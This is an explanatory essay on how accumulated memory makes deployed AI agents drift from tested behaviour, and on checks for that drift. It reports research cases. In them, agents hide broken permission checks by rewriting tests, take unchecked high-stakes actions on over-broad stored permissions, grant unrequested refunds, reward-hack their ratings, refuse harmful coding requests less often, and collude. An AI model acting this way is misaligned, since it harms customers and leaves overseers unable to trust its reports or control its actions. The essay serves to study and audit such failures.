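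METR's figures don't show which view is right. They cover well-specified tasks with clear answers, where Reed would expect fast progress, and METR itself is uncertain how far they apply to wider real-world work. The answer depends on how long useful feedback takes and whether many agents can collect it at once. A thousand sales agents that share a store can gather as much experience in a day as one would in about three years. But adding agents doesn't shorten the wait for any single result. With ρ at 0.9, a loop needs 22 cycles to get nine tenths of its gains. Those cycles take about three weeks if each has to wait a day for feedback, and five and a half years if each has to wait for a quarter's sales figures.

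## How memory can change an agent's behaviour and values, and how to check for it

An agent that gathers experience quickly can also move quickly away from the behaviour its developer tested. Suppose the company lets the sales agent handle complaints, and after a few weeks the agent correctly records that customers who get refunds leave good ratings. It then begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for, though its weights have not changed since release. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent of this kind and uses the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm.

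### From new beliefs to different behaviour

Seth Herd made the general argument in April 2025, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system does and what its developers intended. Herd reasons in four steps:

1. Agents that learn on the job are worth more than agents that don't, so companies will give them memory.
2. Much of what an agent learns takes the form of beliefs, such as which folder a report belongs in.
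3. Beliefs decide how an agent applies its goals. A child who finds out that meat comes from killed animals may become vegetarian while caring about animals no more than before.
4. An agent can therefore keep the goals it got in training and still act on them differently. If it has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and then stores the conclusion that some AIs or animals are people, it will apply the same values to a different group.

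Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful ones. He adds that agents may make their beliefs more coherent by reflecting on them, which could be good or bad for alignment. His evidence in 2025 was anecdotal, and included chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and groups of models whose conversations led to radical statements. He called for experiments, which he said could start before agents are competent.

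Few people would now dispute the first two steps. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested something close to the third. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety or politics, let them talk or read for a while, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool implied an opinion.

| Activity between the two tests | Model | Stated views changed, percent | Actions changed, percent |
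| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten rounds of persuasion by another model, using facts | GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Debate with another model | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| Debate with another model | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Reading long political texts | Grok 4 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Web research on political topics | GPT-5 | 1.7 | 9.9 |

Text in the context can clearly change what a model does. But research, the activity most like an agent's ordinary work, had only a small effect, and some of the smaller changes may only reflect variation in a model's answers. Models' stated views and actions also changed by different amounts. Claude's actions changed more, so asking an agent about its values is a poor way to check them. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to a question, the shifts persisted and showed no consistent trend. The overall slant of a text seems to matter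 more than any one fact in it. This fits poorly with Herd's fourth step, in which a single belief causes the change, and it means an auditor may not find a single note that explains a shift.

Perhaps the best reply to Herd is that memory can also keep an agent's goals steady. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), agents often choose actions that make sense locally but depart from the overall objective, and storing a statement of the goal reduces this. The invoice agent is dangerous because it forgets the ban on changing the ledger. Developers can also train models to interpret notes sensibly, and Herd agrees that aligning the underlying model still matters. A reader commented that most current alignment work would fail on systems that learn. Herd answered more mildly that there is a gap this work probably doesn't cover.

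Removing the notes restores the model's earlier behaviour, so one could argue that the agent's values never changed. But the agent may already have harmed someone while it had the notes. In the experiments below, the notes that caused problems were about confirmations, test repairs and refunds. None of the experiments shows an agent reasoning its way to a new view of who counts as a person.

These experiments involve three processes, which need different repairs.

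| Process | Is an entry false? | What keeps it going | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Usually not | Lessons that the agent applies too widely | Narrow the entries and test the agent on other kinds of task |
| Copied errors | Yes | The agent imitates its own mistakes and stores the result | Correct the entry and everything based on it |
| Rewarded shortcuts | Often not | Feedback that rewards the wrong thing | Change the feedback, then remove the note |

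### Drift without a false note

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. An agent's knowledge drifts when repeated summarising makes stored facts less accurate, its skills drift when a clumsy workaround becomes a habit, and its goals drift when accumulated biases lead it away from its original instructions.

Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused harmful requests far less often when given strategies from its own past work. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4 percent of these requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor successfully carried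 out the remaining quarter of requests. The experiment only compared the agent with and without strategies, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of filling the context with talk about solving coding tasks.

A single reasonable request, once saved to memory, can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it there was no need to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note. In a new session, the agent faced a high-stakes task, such as a payment run, where asking the user or making a simple check would have revealed a problem. The first two rows below show how often it went ahead without doing either. The other rows come from similar experiments with different notes.

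| What the notes were about | What the researchers counted | Model | No memory, percent | With notes, percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user who didn't want to confirm small chores | Unchecked high-stakes actions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1 | 66–81 |
| The same | The same | Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1 | 35–58 |
| A user hurt by uncritical feedback | Sound arguments in which the model claimed to find flaws | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1 | 60 |
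| Legitimate repairs of outdated software tests | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | 74 |
| The same | The same | Claude Fable 5 | 18 | 19 |

Part of the problem arises when agents write notes. Of 599 notes about confirmation, 93 percent gave broader permission than the user had. But the raw transcripts, which preserve exactly what the user said and when, also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10 and 60 percent for the two models in the first rows. So an agent can overgeneralise a lesson when it writes the note, when it reads it, or both.

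In the test-repair experiment, the agents first practised on correct, locked programs with out-of-date tests, where updating the test was the right repair. The researchers then reversed the situation, so that the program contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role, and the test that caught the fault was correct. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82.3 percent of cases with its own notes, compared with 0.8 percent with transcripts and 3.2 percent without memory. Agents mostly hid the fault by changing the test's expected result to match the faulty one. A check for missing tests would not detect this, and anyone who later fixed the safeguard would see the test fail.

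Stronger models don't reliably avoid memory's harmful effects. On the cheating benchmark, the increase was 4 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 45 for the stronger Opus 4.8, but only 1 for Fable 5, the strongest of the five. Yet when given the notes about uncritical feedback, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments. Liang and colleagues designed some of these scenarios to bring out harm and tested mostly Claude models, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use.

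Less dramatic drift may be easier to overlook. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stored preferences led every model tested to choose worse tool settings. Even a small share of biased notes could have nearly the full effect.

### Errors that an agent copies from itself

A false entry does more damage when the agent treats it as an example to follow. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in agents that store finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones. The closer a new task was to a stored one, the more closely the agent's output matched the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the mistake, and then stored its new answer too.

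| What the agent stored | Health-record questions, percent correct | Driving, percent successful | Network attacks, percent correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing in all three cases, though only slightly for network attacks. The model judge helped a lot with health records, but in the driving task it let in enough bad examples that the agent performed worse than it had at the start.

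Such errors spread if each causes more than one new error on average, and die out if each causes fewer. Suppose the agent retrieves each wrong record three times and, half the time, repeats the mistake and stores it. Each wrong record then produces 1.5 more on average, but a filter that catches two thirds of the new ones lowers this to 0.5. An imperfect filter can therefore be enough, but only if it catches the errors that the agent copies most often.

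### Shortcuts that earn a reward

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. It used to be mainly a problem of training. In 2024, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by Pan, He and colleagues, showed that it can happen within a context, with no change to the weights. GPT-3.5 rewrote college application essays five times, using scores and advice from a second copy of itself that acted as a judge. The judge's scores went up, while human readers saw little improvement and rated the last version lower. A third copy that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge and the readers was clear only when the writer and the judge saw the same amount of past discussion, and it was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues also describe another study from that year, in which a model revised tweets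 to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic as well.

Memory lets such a shortcut last beyond one conversation. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In one case, calming replies had earned high ratings, and a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60 percent of cases, but no model did so without the histories.

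The change can be sudden. The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until the test at round 60, when it became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. An instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently only partly solved the problem. It lowered the average rate of harmful choices across the 40 cases from 71.8 to 51.4 percent, and raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 percent.

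Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how experience can overturn a trained habit. Their agents could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which carried a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which carried a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem or about 42 on an easy one, so skipping it on easy problems is usually sensible. The researchers gave the agents up to five easy problems, kept the results in the context, and then tested the agents on hard problems.

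| Model | Tool use at first, percent | After five easy problems | Accuracy at first, percent | After five easy problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO to use the tool | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |

The model with extra training used the tool more at first but least by the end, and its accuracy fell by 14 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which is small enough that the untrained model's drop of 4.5 points could be chance. The agents may have applied a rule that works on easy problems to hard ones, which is a simpler explanation than the shift towards self-interest that Han and colleagues describe.

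In a second experiment, eight agents could each choose to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, and otherwise by 0.8. The others kept what they had. If p is the chance that enough agents join in, colluding pays on average when

```
1.2 × p + 0.8 × (1 - p) > 1        and so      p > 0.5
```

Every agent saw the results of earlier rounds, so one success could raise everyone's estimate of p. When success took four colluders, training against collusion lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent, but the rate then climbed again. When success took six or eight, early failures drove collusion down, often almost to zero. In a third experiment, on bargaining, a model trained to keep to its assigned role continued to do so over six rounds, while models without that training increasingly broke from theirs. Whether experience wears down what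 a model learned in training depends on what the agent's surroundings reward, and here the researchers set the rewards.

A company that finds the refund note can delete it, but as long as customers rate refunds highly, the agent will probably write it again. The company also has to change the feedback, for example by having someone check whether each refund was justified. People can also deliberately put harmful entries into a memory store. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *MemEvoBench* that fixed warnings in the prompt are not a sufficient defence.

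### A model tested empty and used full

Developers usually test a model before release, when its memory is empty, but users may rely on it after it has stored months of notes. Counting mistakes over time isn't enough to show how much this difference matters. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 1,867 real emails from the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated over the months, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, as the emails became more sensitive in the lead-up to the company's collapse.

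The researchers therefore kept the requests the same and changed only the memory. They fed an office assistant a stream of ordinary work, saved a copy of its memory after every 200 interactions, and tested each copy with the same 40 harmless requests. The copies were read-only, so the test couldn't change them. The researchers attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the agent without memory behaved safely on the same request, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the memory.

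For most of the eight memory designs, the violation rate rose as the store grew. In a simulated medical practice and a university office, designs that searched widely through old material reached roughly 30 to 50 percent, while one that favoured recent messages stayed at about 10 to 20 percent. Several designs still showed the trend when the order of past work was shuffled, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. These rates are far above what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers picked requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but rose in the same way.

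Summaries caused some of the problems. In one case, an assistant had handled two accurate emails about severance payments, one of £15,000 and one of £25,000, but its memory kept only the range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which no one had authorised.

A second experiment used agents that work on a developer's computer and keep notes in plain files. Each of the 20 tasks involved a saved routine that could expose passwords, and the researchers added as many as 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's violations rose to two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on the other.

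### What the rules require after release

Most safety rules for advanced models apply to the model itself, while memory changes the system around it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also covered major changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes made the model's earlier safety report out of date. Either policy could apply to a new memory feature, but neither required the company to retest each customer's agent as the agent's notes accumulate.

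The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety report if a model's abilities change materially after release, for example because it has new tools, or if its use in other systems changes materially. They also agree to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. These duties come closest to covering improvement without retraining, but they apply to the model's provider, which may never see notes on a customer's server. They don't apply to the company that runs the sales agent, which can read the notes.

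Independent evaluators such as METR work by agreement with laboratories, so they can recommend testing an agent with months of accumulated memory but can't require it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as its own safety boundary, with separate controls on what an agent may write, keep, retrieve and delete. For now, that work falls mostly to whoever runs the agent.

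### Five checks, in order

The harness should **save a dated copy of the memory after every change**, along with the instructions, the harness settings and the name of the model. If the agent behaved well in March and badly in May, the company can test the versions in between to find when the behaviour changed. If the behaviour went bad once and stayed bad, the company can test the middle version, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. With 64 versions, this takes about six tests. Comparing versions can show when something changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

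**Each entry should include a record of where it came from.** For a note that a user doesn't want to confirm actions, this means the date, the session and the task, such as deleting temporary tables. A reviewer can then see that nobody gave permission for payments. Reviewers can also use the record to find everything the agent based on a wrong entry. The record helps less when a note is true but the agent applies it too widely. Liang and colleagues had the confirmation notes rated for how much they permitted, and the ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so reviewers also need to watch what the agent does with its notes.

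**Safety tests should be rerun with the agent's real memory.** The tests should use a read-only copy and include situations unlike those in the notes. For example, an agent whose notes are all about reports should also be tested on payments, access rights and messages to outsiders. These tests can catch drift from any cause, but only if they retrieve the relevant notes. They will also miss some rare failures. If an agent passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, or about three failures a day for an agent that handles 100 requests a day. Failures can also begin between tests, as they did with the refund agent. It is safest to repeat the tests after any change to text that every session loads, and on a regular schedule for the rest of the memory.

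**Compare with a wiped copy.** Without this step, the company can't tell whether a failure comes from the memory or from the model. Suppose both versions face the same 200 tests:

| | Wiped copy safe | Wiped copy unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent with memory safe** | 179 | 3 |
| **Agent with memory unsafe** | 14 | 4 |

Memory may have caused 14 failures and prevented 3. The 4 failures that both versions share probably come from the model or its instructions. Since a model's answers vary, some of the 14 and the 3 will be due to chance, and repeating those tests shows which. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* adds a useful third version, an agent with neutral notes. Subtracting that agent's errors separates the effect of the notes' content from the effect of having extra text in the context.

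The same comparison can identify a single entry responsible for a change. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares runs that differ in one memory and records how that memory affects the agent's next action, security and whether the agent finishes the task. This can miss duplicates. If two notes both say that confirmation isn't needed, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks harmless. The company should also test removing groups of similar notes.

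Some of this checking can happen while the agent is working. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97 and 98 percent of violations in the two simulated offices. Judging from the reported scores, only about half of its alarms were correct in the medical practice, and about two in five at the university. That is accurate enough for an alarm to trigger a second attempt without memory, but there are too many false alarms for a person to review every one.

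**Restore an earlier state.** The company has to restore everything that changed. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a description of itself as decisive and brief, let it collect memories under that description, and then put back the original, cautious description while keeping the memories. A second model scored how strongly the new manner showed in the agent's answers:

```
original description, no memories       2.0
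new description, with memories          7.0
original description, memories kept     5.4

share of the shift that remained  =  (5.4 - 2.0) / (7.0 - 2.0)  =  0.68
```

About two thirds of the change remained, although this first test had only five tasks and one family of models. In a follow-up with two other models, ten tasks and a fixed set of unrelated notes, the answers also stayed far from the originals. But almost any added text changes a model's answers, so the follow-up can't show that the agent had kept its decisive manner.

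Tallam also notes that restoring the description and clearing the memories gives the model exactly the same input as at the start. For an agent with fixed weights, a complete reset therefore restores the original behaviour, apart from random variation. This is a safety advantage, because an agent that has changed its own weights can be restored only if someone kept the old ones. However, the reset also removes useful lessons, and it doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid.

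### Whether readable notes are safer

People often prefer written memory to changes in the weights partly because they can read it. Tallam rates how easily people can observe each part of an agent on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives self-descriptions 1, memory 0.55 and weights 0.15. The numbers are illustrative, but the order is plausible. But a reviewer can read what an agent stored without knowing how strongly it will affect the next decision. A note about keeping tests up to date also looks like routine maintenance, yet an agent used such notes to hide broken safeguards.

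There may also be too many notes for people to read. If the sales agent writes one 60-token note for each of 100 questions a day, it produces about 4,500 words, which take 20 minutes to read. Reading the notes from a thousand such agents would take more than 40 people working full time. A company can have a model review the notes instead, but a model that has seen the same discussion as the agent may share its mistakes, as the GPT-3.5 judge did with the essays. It makes sense to give the reviewer the notes and the original evidence without the agent's reasoning.

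Notes may also become harder to understand. Space in the context is limited, which gives an agent a reason to use abbreviations that may mean little to anyone else, even if nobody intends secrecy. A company can test for this by having a different model rewrite the notes in plain language and giving the agent the new version. If the agent does much worse, the original wording contained something that was lost in the rewrite. The company can also show people some of the notes and ask them to predict what the agent will do in a given case. If they usually guess wrong, reading the notes offers little protection.

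Deletion works only for the copies the company can find. Another agent may have reworded a note, so an exact search won't match it. A model trained on the notes also keeps what it learned after the files are gone.
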